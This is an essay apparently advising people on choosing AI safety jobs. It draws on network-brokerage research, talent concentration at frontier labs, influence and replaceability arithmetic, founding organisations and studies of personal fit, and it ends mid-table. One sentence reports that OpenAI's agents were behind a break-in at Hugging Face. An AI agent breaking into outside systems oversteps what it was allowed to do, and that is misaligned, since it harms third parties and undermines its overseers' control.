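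The sociologist Ronald Burt calls a gap between groups that rarely talk a "structural hole", and people who link such groups "brokers". *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) examines whether brokers have better ideas, using data on 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. In an online survey, Burt asked each manager for one idea to improve the supply chain, the names of people they discussed such things with, and how often those people talked to each other, and 455 managers answered. The company had plenty of gaps to bridge. Among 89 senior people at the core of the network, only 15 of 514 connections ran directly between business units.

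Burt measured how closed each manager's circle was with a score called network constraint. Let p<sub>ij</sub> be the share of manager i's networking time and energy that goes to contact j, and let q stand for each of the manager's other contacts. Then

constraint = Σ<sub>j</sub> (p<sub>ij</sub> + Σ<sub>q</sub> p<sub>iq</sub> p<sub>qj</sub>)²

The second term inside the brackets grows when the contacts spend time with each other. For example, a manager with four equally close contacts who never talk to each other scores 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. If the four also divide their time equally between the manager and one another, the score is 4 × (1/4 + 3/16)², or about 0.77. A high score means a closed circle of contacts. Burt adjusted the scores for small, dense networks and then multiplied them by 100.

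Two senior managers then rated the ideas from 1 to 5 for the value they could create, without seeing who had proposed them. If a manager dismissed an idea, it counted as zero.

| Network constraint | Average rating | Ideas both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 45 (most open) | 2.4 | 14% |
| 46 to 71 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 72 to 100 (most closed) | 1.5 | 43% |

Higher-ranking and more educated managers also had better ideas, but those differences disappeared once Burt allowed for network constraint. The company rewarded brokers too. After allowing for age, he estimated that managers with very open networks had a 68% chance of a promotion or an above-average pay rise the next year, compared with 28% for those with completely closed networks.

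Burt also measured centrality, for example by counting how many colleagues named a manager as someone they talked to. Central managers were often brokers too, and they earned more, but mainly because they held senior posts. Once he allowed for rank and brokerage, centrality did not improve his predictions of pay or promotion by a statistically significant amount. This is a reason to be wary of joining an organisation simply because it is the best connected.

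The study covers only one company and shows only a correlation. Curious people may simply have both wider contacts and better ideas. Burt's full model explained only about 15% of the variation in ratings. The judges each ran a large business unit and may have favoured ideas about coordination between units, which is what brokers know most about. Burt doubts that this explains the result but accepts that only an experiment could settle it. *Network Structure of Advantage* (Burt, 2012), a later review, still describes the link between achievement and structural holes as a correlation.

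A candidate is also choosing an organisation, whereas Burt compared people within one. He does cite some evidence about whole organisations, including a study of Canadian biotechnology companies by Baum, Calabrese and Silverman. Companies that started with more varied partners increased their revenue faster and obtained far more patents. However, patents and revenue are poor measures of safety. Connecting groups makes people more effective whether their work is good or bad, and Burt notes that such brokerage has also helped people succeed in organised crime and fraud.

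In Burt's account, the simplest thing a broker can do is tell each group about the other's interests and difficulties. An evaluator's staff may not know that a regulator can act only on evidence gathered in a certain way, and the regulator may not know that gathering it that way would take three more weeks of access than developers allow. Somebody who has worked with both could spot the problem before the evaluator wastes months on a report the regulator can't use.

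### Karnofsky's move to Carnegie

Before he joined Anthropic in 2025, Holden Karnofsky moved away from the centre of the field. He left Open Philanthropy, the large funder he had helped to build, and became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he says he left because he no longer did much grantmaking and didn't want people to be confused about his part in funding decisions. Carnegie appealed to him because it would connect him with people "well outside my usual network", some of whom understood international affairs and were interested in AI risks serious enough to threaten international security.

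Several other things made the move practical. Carnegie's president already took the biggest risks from AI seriously, and its leaders liked Karnofsky's work and offered him freedom to continue it. One of its scholars, Matt Sheehan, specialised in Chinese AI, which Karnofsky considered crucial. Karnofsky had spent about a year working on ways to detect dangerous AI abilities early and get developers to commit to pausing if they didn't have protections ready in time. He thought this approach could win support beyond the people already worried about AI.

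Karnofsky also stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for a time, which kept him connected to his old network while he built a new one. Someone who changes fields and loses touch with former colleagues still has only one network. Karnofsky was also unusual in bringing years of knowledge and contacts that people at Carnegie lacked. A new graduate who joined the same think tank would have little knowledge and few contacts to share between the two groups.

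Commenters on Karnofsky's announcement raised two problems with moves like his to Carnegie. One asked how to find ideas that both appeal to a wider audience and reduce risk, since some only do the first. Karnofsky answered that he was enthusiastic about investigating worrying AI incidents but had no big insights into other ways of building a wider coalition. Another commenter thought his wife's stake in Anthropic was more alarming if he was going to influence national policy. Karnofsky replied that readers would have to judge his arguments themselves. His post explains what he hoped to gain from Carnegie, but it can't show whether the move changed any policy.

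### When everyone chooses the centre

Each good researcher who joins a well-connected employer makes it better connected, which attracts the next one. In AI, this has particularly benefited Anthropic. Zeki's analysis covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. The trend isn't new. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes a 2025 analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way.

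The 22-to-1 figure partly reflects Anthropic's growth. Zeki found that its technical headcount had grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind. If two companies each start the year with 100 people and lose 10, they are equally good at keeping staff. But the one that grows by 152% hires 162 people, or about 16 for each person who left, while the one that grows by 27% hires 37, or fewer than 4 for each.

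These figures also mix safety staff with everyone else, so they don't measure how much of the safety field works at Anthropic. Some individual moves fit the pattern. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in distress, now works under Jan Leike, another former OpenAI researcher. Arthur Conmy left Google in June 2026 to work on safety at Anthropic, according to Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*. But Mrinank Sharma and Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety teams in the same year, and these few cases don't show whether more safety researchers are joining Anthropic than leaving it.

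Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may be taking too much of the field's talent and calls this "a real concern". He mentions the risks of people thinking alike, being reluctant to speak out against Anthropic, and relying too much on one company. He also mentions unhealthy effects on status and the possibility that some people would be more useful elsewhere.

People who work together tend to think alike and so share mistakes. If most experts on a risk work at Anthropic and misjudge it, few people outside will know enough to correct them. Dependence on one company also means a single decision could stop many projects at once. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, and a similar closure would do far more damage at a company that employed half the specialists in a subject.

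People can be reluctant to criticise their employer even when its rules are generous. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval for public writing about his work there, but can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He expects that social pressure may still affect what he says. He also notes that Anthropic used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, though it has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. Outsiders may feel similar pressure if they hope for a job at Anthropic or have close friends there.

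Unfilled posts elsewhere are the hardest downside to see. Anthropic can usually replace a strong applicant who turns it down with someone nearly as good, but a government institute that struggles to recruit may have to cancel a project, and nobody outside will notice.

Carlsmith thinks concentration also has some benefits, such as more colleagues with a similar focus. Burt's paper cites research by Reagans and McEvily that partly supports this, showing that complex knowledge moves more easily within a tightly connected group. A hard technical problem may well need five specialists who talk every day. However, the people who join get most of this benefit, while the drawbacks affect the whole field, so many individually sensible decisions can put too many people in one place. Carlsmith admits that his own decision adds to the problem.

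### Choosing between the centre and the edge

A candidate should prefer a central employer if they have few contacts in the field, or if the work depends on people or information available only there. Once they could get most of the same news by messaging former colleagues, they should prefer a job that links those colleagues to a group they rarely reach, provided someone in the new group wants the work and can act on it. A more distant position, with few ties to either group, suits people whose job is to criticise the central organisations or pursue an idea those organisations have dismissed.

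To compare two offers, the candidate can list the ten people they would probably talk to most in each job, cross out anyone whose news would reach them anyway, and mark anyone left who could use their results. If the list for a frontier company has two names left, one marked, and the list for a government institute has six left, three marked, the institute is the better-connected job for this person, even if the company is far more central. If a list has many names left but none marked, the job is probably isolated, and it is worth taking only if the work would be worth doing without an audience for several years.

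## Influence: what the role can change and what you would add

A job at a well-connected organisation may still carry little power, because very few people make the biggest decisions about AI. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (Reed, 2026) quotes Irving, until recently chief scientist of AISI, as saying that fewer than ten people could probably slow AI down if they all agreed to. They would include the heads of AI companies and the leaders of a couple of countries. Almost everyone else in the field tries to influence those people's decisions or makes smaller ones, such as what to test a model for. A candidate has to estimate which decisions a role can change, and how many of those would change anyway if someone else took the job.

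### Estimating influence from decisions

Job advertisements tend to describe influence over a subject, such as "our approach to catastrophic risk". Nobody can estimate that, so the candidate should turn the subject into decisions that someone will actually make, such as whether to release a model before its tests are finished. Then

influence = decisions per year × chance of changing one × what is at stake

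and a role that touches several kinds of decision gets the sum. The stake is the difference between the two possible outcomes, however important the subject is. Whether a report calls the risk of extinction "serious" or "severe" may make no difference to anybody.

The figures below are invented.

| Role | Decision | Times a year | Chance of changing one | Stake (units) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
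| Policy adviser at a frontier AI company | What to tell lawmakers about a bill | 40 | 1% | 10 | 4 |
| Safety reviewer at the same company | On what conditions to release a model | 4 | 10% | 30 | 12 |
| Research lead at a small nonprofit | Which project to start next | 3 | 60% | 5 | 9 |

The adviser is involved in the most decisions but has the least influence. The reviewer ranks above the research lead only if the 10% estimate is right, because at 5% the reviewer's total falls to 6, so that percentage is the number to ask about in the interview. It should also subtract the releases the reviewer makes worse. If the stakes are the same, a reviewer who improves 12% of releases and worsens 2% has a net chance of 10%.

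The best person to ask is whoever had the job last. The candidate can ask about the last five decisions of each kind, what the person recommended and what happened. If the company changed three of the ten releases that the last reviewer objected to, the reviewer's objections changed at most 30% of them, since other people may have objected too. If the job is new, the candidate can ask the interviewer to describe a recent decision and say when someone in this role would have heard about it. It is a bad sign if that would have been after the launch date was fixed.

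### Authority, money, advice and a public voice

Formal authority is the right to make or block a decision, and job titles are poor evidence of it. Sam Altman has called the job of head of preparedness at OpenAI, which deals with severe risks from the company's models, "a critical role at an important time". But OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry from the job in mid-2024, and two senior executives took over his duties. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that one of them then left the company and the other moved to lead recruiting, which left nobody in the job on a dedicated, permanent basis. OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness in December 2025.

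A grand title can follow a loss of authority. OpenAI dissolved Joshua Achiam's mission alignment team in February 2026, and he became the company's chief futurist. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, says he decided to leave in July without giving one specific reason, and OpenAI had not named a replacement. Someone can also have full authority over a team without having any over the subject it works on. Ball (2026) announced that he would lead a new OpenAI team, Strategic Futures, with a mandate to help the company's leadership shape AI policy. Presumably he decides what the team works on and the leadership decides the policy. The job could be very influential, but only if the leadership often takes the team's advice. A candidate for any senior post should ask what the person in that post can stop and who can overrule them.

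Control of resources means deciding how to spend money, computing power or other people's time. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 people work as grantmakers in AI safety, and that they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The size of a budget overstates its holder's influence. If a grantmaker oversees $8 million a year and a colleague would have spent 90% of it the same way, the grantmaker changes where $800,000 goes. A new grantmaker may be most useful reading proposals that nobody else has time to read. Jake Mendel, who works at Coefficient Giving, says that if his team isn't doing something people wish it would, lack of capacity is a good guess at the reason.

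Expert advice can matter even when the adviser is new and has no vote. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that in his first few days at the institute, he worked on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies, to get the technical details right. Who gives the advice also matters, because governments sometimes listen only to other governments, Irving told 80,000 Hours. They paid much more attention when AISI presented work by METR or Apollo Research alongside its own than they would have if either group had approached them directly.

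People often mistake access for this kind of influence. In 2018 or 2019, when Irving and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they discussed at a blackboard whether a model trained to behave well would still do so once it became far more capable. Amodei expected that it would. Irving doubted it, and in 2026 he still thinks the companies rely on that assumption too much. Amodei may be right, but few safety researchers will ever have better access to a future chief executive, and by Irving's account it did not win him the argument. After eight years in the industry, Irving told TIME in 2024 that AI companies cannot easily put safety ahead of economic pressure, even if they want to. A candidate offered "a seat at the table" should ask which decisions the last person in that seat changed, rather than how many meetings they attended.

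Public statements reach people the employee will never meet, as Jacob Coxon's resignation did. The audience may belong to the person more than to the role. A well-known writer keeps most of their audience after changing jobs, while a government spokesperson keeps very little. In either case, the employer may have a say in what its staff publish, so the candidate should ask who has to approve an article and when they last refused one.

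### What 1,300 signatures did

Employees can also act together, but the effect is hard to measure. An example is Pacing the Frontier, their letter of 28 July 2026 on slowing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. There were 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August.

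The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop technical tools and rules for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down.

The letter did get the companies to take a public position. According to SmarterX, which produces an AI podcast, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it with official statements. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints OpenAI's statement, in which the company says it believes the world will at some point need to pace AI progress and hopes to contribute to US government-led work on the tools. Employees who want a slowdown can now quote their own employer, which probably makes the subject easier to raise at work.

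There is no good evidence that the letter led to what its signatories asked for. A signature doesn't oblige a company to do anything, and no report cited here traces a US government decision to the letter. The heads of several companies did call for slower progress in September, but by then Coxon had resigned and more incidents had come to light. Even the mood in July had another obvious cause, since OpenAI had revealed a week before the letter that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He might have talked about pacing AI that summer even without the letter.

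The letter is also a weak test of what employees can make their employers do, because some of the employers signed it. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Employees asked more of management in another letter. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies urged them to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had refused, so the signatories were asking their own employers to turn down business.

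Being able to sign letters is a poor reason to take a job. If a letter with 1,324 signatures has a 5% chance of bringing about a change worth 1,000 units, its expected value is 50 units, or about 0.04 per signatory. The last few signatories probably added less than that, while the people who wrote the text and persuaded the first hundred colleagues added far more. Collective action therefore belongs in the estimate mainly for a candidate who would organise it.

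### What happens if the candidate says no

Estimates of counterfactual impact vary widely with how easily the employer could fill the job. Suppose Ana has an offer for job X, Ben is the runner-up, and each has a fallback.

| | Job X | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 units | 6 units |
| Ben | 8 units | 5 units |

If Ana takes X, the total is 10 + 5 = 15 units. If she declines, it is 8 + 6 = 14, so taking X adds 1 unit.

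If nobody else could fill X, Ben works in his fallback whatever Ana does, so his 5 units cancel out. Ana then adds 10 − 6 = 4 units by taking X, four times as much as before, even though the job and her ability are the same.

Rearranging the first sum gives (10 − 8) − (6 − 5) = 1. Ana should take X because she would produce 2 units more than Ben there, but only 1 more than him in their fallback jobs. Being better than Ben at X isn't enough. If her fallback were worth 8.5 units, the result would be 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, and she would do more good by leaving X to him, even though she personally would produce more at X.

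Most posts fall between these two cases. If p is the chance that X stays empty when Ana declines, taking it adds 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, units. A slow search also increases what Ana adds. If the job lasts two years and the employer would need six months to hire Ben, X would be empty for a quarter of that time if Ana declined, so she adds 1.75 units by taking it.

The sum assumes that the employer would choose Ben, that he would accept, and that he would add his full 5 units in the fallback. It also assumes that nobody else changes jobs, although someone may take Ana's fallback if she doesn't. An employer that hires everyone above a certain standard might hire both Ana and Ben. Finally, the sum assumes that one scale can measure very different kinds of work.

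A small error in estimating Ben's output can greatly change the estimate of what Ana would add. If Ben would produce 9 units in X instead of 8, Ana adds nothing by taking the role, and if he would produce 7, she adds 2. She has probably never met him, so she is unlikely to estimate his output that accurately. This is the practical reason for 80,000 Hours' view that replaceability is too hard to model to be given much weight.

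Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, writes that if someone turns down a skilled job, often nobody fills it, because no suitable substitute is available. In its early days, 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested instead that a person need only compare themselves with whoever would otherwise have taken the job, and that their direct impact was typically near zero. Todd calls this early version, which 80,000 Hours had used as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs, "misleadingly simple".

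The arithmetic doesn't support that defence anyway. Suppose X is harmful, and that Ana, who is better at it, would do 10 units of harm there and Ben 8. Their fallbacks are still worth 6 units of good for Ana and 5 for Ben. If Ana takes X instead of Ben, the total changes by (−10 + 5) − (−8 + 6) = −3. Of those 3 units, 2 come from the extra harm she does in X and 1 from giving up the better fallback.

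### The only senior person, or one of many

Irving uses a similar argument about safety researchers at AI companies. When 80,000 Hours asked him whether people who worry about safety are wrong to work there rather than in government, he replied that "on the margin they are in fact wrong", and that many should leave. His main reason is that the companies already have many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government body or a nonprofit.

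How much less a new member adds to a larger team depends on how fast the returns fall, and Irving gives no figures. Suppose a team's output is 10 times the square root of its size. The fifth member of a small team adds 10 × (√5 − √4), or about 2.4 units, while the 101st member of a large one adds about 0.5. If a unit of research is worth the same on both teams, joining the small one is nearly five times as useful. Joining the large team at a company would be as useful only if each unit of its research were worth about five times as much, because the company has better models or the research reaches the people who build them. Someone who believes the company has such an advantage can use this calculation to work out how big the advantage has to be.

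Irving expects researchers to object that nobody else is pursuing their agenda. He thinks they see themselves too narrowly, because a senior researcher knows enough to advise a government on many subjects. He also thinks their company would pick up some of the work they left behind. But he says it would probably be bad if every safety researcher left the companies for government, so he is advising only the next few people to move.

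He has also changed his mind about what independent organisations can do. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to fit better inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". He accepts that some work is easiest inside a company, such as research that needs full-scale training or complete access to the newest models. But he thinks the companies' safety teams cover a fairly narrow range of strategies, and he told 80,000 Hours that they do hardly any theory. If so, an outsider who works on theory would add research that the companies mostly aren't doing.

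His argument is much stronger for senior people than for beginners. He says AISI finds it far easier to hire talented junior staff than senior researchers, and that the juniors sometimes need advice from more experienced people. A strong graduate who declines a place there probably leaves it to another strong graduate, as Ana leaves X to Ben, but an experienced research director may leave a gap. Whether someone would do well as a director is a matter of personal fit.

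There are good reasons to discount some of this. Irving cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that is hiring researchers, and had said he would keep advising AISI after he left. Returns don't always diminish from the start, because a team of two may be too small to finish anything. The researchers governments most want are often the hardest for a company to replace, so they may have more power over its decisions than the average member of a large team.

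A post can also be unique without being hard to fill. An institute has only one chief scientist, but twenty people might be able to do the job. The candidate should ask how long the post has been empty and what work has stopped as a result. The right figure is closer to 4 units if the employer cancelled a project because nobody could lead it, and closer to 1 if a deputy has run everything well for a year.

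### Which posts stay empty

Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety work, and Constellation argued in spring 2026 that research jobs are no longer the hardest to fill. They said employers struggle more to find generalists, meaning people who run programmes, manage staff, recruit or start projects, and that founders, chiefs of staff and communications specialists are scarce too. They based this on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They report that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other posts often get hundreds of applications, but only zero to five come from people who meet the core requirements, which include knowing the field and caring about its aims.

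Uneven training is one likely cause of the shortage. By their count, more than 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work will train around 300. The shortage is worst in jobs such as running a fellowship, where someone has to judge which research matters. For some office work, such as accounting and law, employers can usually hire experienced people who know nothing about AI safety.

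The amount Ana adds varies widely across the range from zero to five other qualified applicants. Suppose each of them is as good as Ben and has a 50% chance of still being available when Ana declines. Ana adds 4 units if there are no others, 2.5 if there is one, 1.75 if there are two, and about 1.1 if there are five. So it is worth asking the employer how many finalists it has and what it would do if the candidate said no. Many employers will answer honestly, although they have a reason to make the candidate feel essential.

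BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, spoke to hiring managers at more than ten organisations, who talked more about experience than type of job. They most wanted people who could lead work without supervision and who cared deeply about AI risk. BlueDot's examples include engineers, research leads, and policy and communications staff, which suggests that senior researchers are scarce even if junior ones aren't. The examples are composites, and BlueDot doesn't say how many managers mentioned each role. MATS also interviewed employers and found that they are extremely selective about junior researchers, because experienced researchers are in short supply and few people have time to supervise juniors. MATS says its report is "not a quantitative study".

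All these organisations offer a remedy for the shortage they describe. BlueDot recommends its own free course. Kairos and Constellation were announcing a three-month residency for generalists. Kairos is also an employer. It has raised $50 million and grown from three people to twelve in 2026, and it wants to reach eighteen by the end of the year. They may still be right about the shortage, and spending their own money on it suggests they believe in it. But nobody has published a count of vacancies across the field or of how long they last, so a shortage of generalists is likely but its size is unknown.

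A post may also stay empty for reasons that have little to do with its importance. The pay may be too low, which is common at organisations of fewer than 50 people, or applicants may have heard that the manager is difficult. Some employers set requirements that few people can meet, such as ten years' experience and deep knowledge of a field that hardly existed ten years ago. If a post has been open for a year, a candidate can ask whether the employer has raised the salary or relaxed the requirements, because an employer that has done neither may not consider the work very important.

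### Starting an organisation

A founder's job doesn't exist until the founder creates it, so it looks like the extreme case of a job that nobody else would fill. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that the field holds back its own growth by giving researchers more status and better pay than the people who build organisations. He wants AI safety to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, and thinks founders and training programmes are the main limit on that growth. MATS's applications from would-be mentors were growing by 50% a year, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. At that rate, the field would be about six times larger after eight years. Growing tenfold would take about 33% a year, and a hundredfold about 78%.

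Kidd declares his interest as a founder and admits that his post contains "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would like. His interest has grown since, as he has joined the board of Catalyze Impact, one of the incubators he recommends, and advises another, Halcyon Futures. His own organisation, MATS, needs people who can build institutions. Its *Recruiting Lead* advert describes a plan to fill more than 40 roles over the next year, including a chief operating officer.

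In the longest reply to his post, a commenter attacks the idea that more founders would mean more safety, pointing out that the best-known founders to come out of AI safety started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Anyone who only wants the field to grow, the commenter argues, could join a large employer that already hires many people. A nonprofit gets no market feedback when its work is useless, so its founder needs a good understanding of the problem, ideally shown in published writing. The commenter expects that young people without that understanding will mostly end up selling training tasks to the big AI companies.

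Kidd answered that he had other founders in mind, such as those of METR, Redwood and GovAI. He knew of only two startups that had come out of AI safety and were of the kind the commenter feared, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. The commenter replied that such businesses had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. They also disagreed about whether founders should publish. Kidd thinks founders should test their ideas on other people, but not necessarily by writing research or forum posts. He agrees that the founder of a research organisation should often lead its papers.

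Several other commenters doubted the claim that founders multiply the efforts of others. One had helped with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020, hoping for this effect. The clearest change they saw was in a participant who had shown little interest in AI safety, was persuaded to work on it, and within months took a job at OpenAI making models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm. Another warned that founders must make hard judgements without a mentor to correct them, and recommended getting some experience in the field before starting an organisation.

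Even a successful organisation adds much less than its total output. Suppose a founder who would have produced 10 units in another job hires six people who produce 9 units each, for a total of 54. If all six would otherwise have produced 7 units each elsewhere in AI safety, the founder has added 54 − 42 − 10 = 2 units. If three of them would otherwise have worked outside the field and contributed nothing to it, the founder has added 54 − 21 − 10 = 23 units. Kidd's case therefore depends on founders bringing new people into the field, or making people already in it far more productive. This calculation leaves out the chance of failure and what the donors would have funded instead.

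One commenter advised against starting a fifth organisation that tests models, and suggested looking for a problem that everyone else is neglecting. A would-be founder can easily check whether a problem is neglected by asking the first six people they hope to hire what they'll do if the organisation never opens. If most already have similar work lined up at METR or Redwood, the founder would probably do more good by joining one of those organisations.

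## Personal fit: predicting how well you would do the job

The conclusion in the example of Ana and Ben depended on how much each would produce in the job. Nobody can know that before they start, so candidates have to predict it, and they tend to base their prediction on how they feel about the work.

Personal fit has four parts. The first is expected performance, or how good someone's work would be compared with other people's. The second is motivation, or whether they would keep doing the job's ordinary tasks when nobody was checking. The third is a sustainable pace, or an amount of work they could keep up for years. The fourth is agreement with the organisation's values, publishing rules and way of making decisions. A former journalist might write excellent policy briefs and enjoy the work, but still burn out on a team that answers ministers' questions at midnight.

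Fit matters so much because it multiplies the value of the role:

contribution = value of the role per year to an average performer × performance relative to average × years in the role

Suppose an average person would contribute 10 units of value a year in a policy job and 14 in a safety role at a frontier AI company. A candidate who would be 1.5 times as good as average in the policy job and 0.8 times as good in the company job would contribute 15 units a year in policy and 11.2 at the company. If she could keep up the policy job for four years and the company job for only two, the totals would be 60 and 22.4, although she would presumably do something useful after leaving the company.

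Ngo's opinion that fit "swamps other differences" is right only if a person's performance varies more between jobs than the value of the jobs does. If the same candidate would be 1.1 times as good as average in the policy job and 0.9 times as good as average in the company job, the company job would still be worth more, at 12.6 units compared with 11.

### Enjoying the subject

The daily work of a job may differ greatly from reading about its subject, yet people often judge their fit by how much they enjoy the reading. Someone fascinated by whether AI systems could deceive people may spend most of a research job finding out why programs crashed. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo notes that many junior researchers want to do conceptual research, which means working out ideas without running experiments. He advises them to assume that such work is mostly useless until it leads to code or proofs,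 and that they will have to produce those themselves.

Ngo thinks people rarely dislike work they are good at, because being good at something is often enjoyable. If someone does, he suggests they carry on until even a string of successes doesn't excite them, and then probably change direction. He doesn't discuss people who enjoy work they are bad at. These people are harder to help, because they have little reason to look for evidence that they are doing badly.

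Ngo's sign of ability is feeling confused or frustrated that everyone else is missing the point or doing the work badly. A few leading researchers told him they had never felt this. Overconfident people presumably feel it too, so it is weak evidence until someone else confirms your ability.

### Fit predicts satisfaction better than performance

*Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) combined the results of 172 studies. It counted someone as fitting a job if the job suited their abilities or gave them what they wanted from work. Studies of fit with the organisation mostly compared the person's values with the employer's. The table shows how strongly each kind of fit correlated with four outcomes, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

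| Fit with | Job satisfaction | Overall performance | Intention to quit | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.46 | −0.28 |
| The organisation | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.35 | −0.27 |
| The work group | 0.31 | 0.19 | −0.22 | not given |
| The supervisor | 0.44 | 0.18 | not given | not given |

A correlation of 0.20 is small. If fit and performance both follow bell curves and you pick two employees at random, the one who fits the job better will perform better about 56% of the time. The one who fits the organisation better will perform better about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Job fit is more closely related to satisfaction, and the employee who fits the job better will be more satisfied about 69% of the time.

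Even the link with satisfaction depends on who judges the fit. When employees judged it themselves, the correlation between job fit and satisfaction was 0.58. When researchers got their description of the job from another source, it fell to 0.28. Some people probably say they fit a job because they are happy in it. The correlation between fit with the organisation and how much employees helped beyond their main tasks was 0.45 when the same person rated both, but 0.06 when different people did. The drop was less clear for ratings of overall performance.

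Impressions of fit also affect hiring. Direct impressions that an applicant fitted the organisation correlated at 0.50 with job offers, while fit that researchers worked out indirectly, by comparing separate descriptions of the applicant and the organisation, correlated at only 0.03. An interviewer's comment that "you'd fit in really well here" may therefore be a better sign that the candidate will get an offer than that they would do the job well.

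Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that performance correlated more strongly with whether a job gave people what they wanted (0.20) than with whether it matched their abilities (0.12), the opposite of what they had expected. But the estimate for abilities comes from only 547 people, so it is poor evidence that getting what you want from a job matters more than being able to do it. These studies also mostly cover people whom an employer had already hired, so few of them can have been very bad at the work.

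A candidate should therefore treat agreement with an organisation mainly as evidence of whether they would be satisfied there. Shared values are a better guide to this than similar personalities. The correlation with satisfaction was 0.51 for shared values and 0.08 for similar personalities, although only five fairly small studies measured personality.

### How much better the best people are

A small improvement in fit could matter a lot if the best people do many times as much as the average. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) examined the output of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples. In 186 of the samples, the results were closer to a power law, in which a few people far outdo everyone else, than to a bell curve.

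Their largest study counted the articles that 490,185 researchers published in the top five journals of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. About 66% of the researchers published fewer articles than average, and the top 1% produced 10% of the output. Researchers at the 84th percentile published 2 more articles than the median researcher, those at the 97.7th percentile published 7 more, and those at the 99.9th published 25 more. On a bell curve, those gaps would have been 2, 4 and 6.

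In *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014), Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied that such extreme results may come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They set out seven conditions a measure should meet, including that it reflects what people actually do and combines several kinds of behaviour. An article count leaves out teaching, reviewing and checking other people's work, and it depends partly on editors' decisions.

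Another problem is that O'Boyle and Aguinis counted only researchers who had published in a top journal at least once. Marritt writes in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* that the main demonstration by Beck and colleagues concerned samples taken only from the upper end of a distribution. If you take the top 2.3% of a population that follows a perfect bell curve, 61% of that group will fall below the group's own average, not far from the 66% among researchers. But this kind of selection explains the very top less well. In the selected group, the three gaps would be in the ratio 1 to 2.5 to 4.2, whereas the researchers' gaps were in the ratio 1 to 3.5 to 12.5.

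Research output is therefore probably very unequal, but this doesn't prove Ngo right. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared different people in the same line of work, whereas Ngo's claim is about the same person in different jobs. If the most productive researchers would have excelled at anything, their lead has nothing to do with fit. The claim is more plausible for very different kinds of work, such as research and operations, than for similar jobs at two evaluators. When the tasks are nearly the same, the manager and the mission probably matter more.

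### How well employers predict performance

Employers have a strong reason to predict performance but find it difficult. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that most hiring methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

The error came from a statistical correction. Employers hire only some of their applicants, so the people hired have a narrower range of scores than the applicants, which makes a test look less useful than it is. Researchers had been correcting for this in every study. But about 80% of the studies tested current employees, whom the employer had chosen in other ways, so the problem was usually small and the correction too big. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and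 new estimates. Sackett and colleagues preferred to make no correction where they lacked good data, so some true figures may be a little higher.

| Method | Estimate in 1998 | Revised estimate | Chance of picking the better of two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Interests | 0.10 | 0.24 | 58% |
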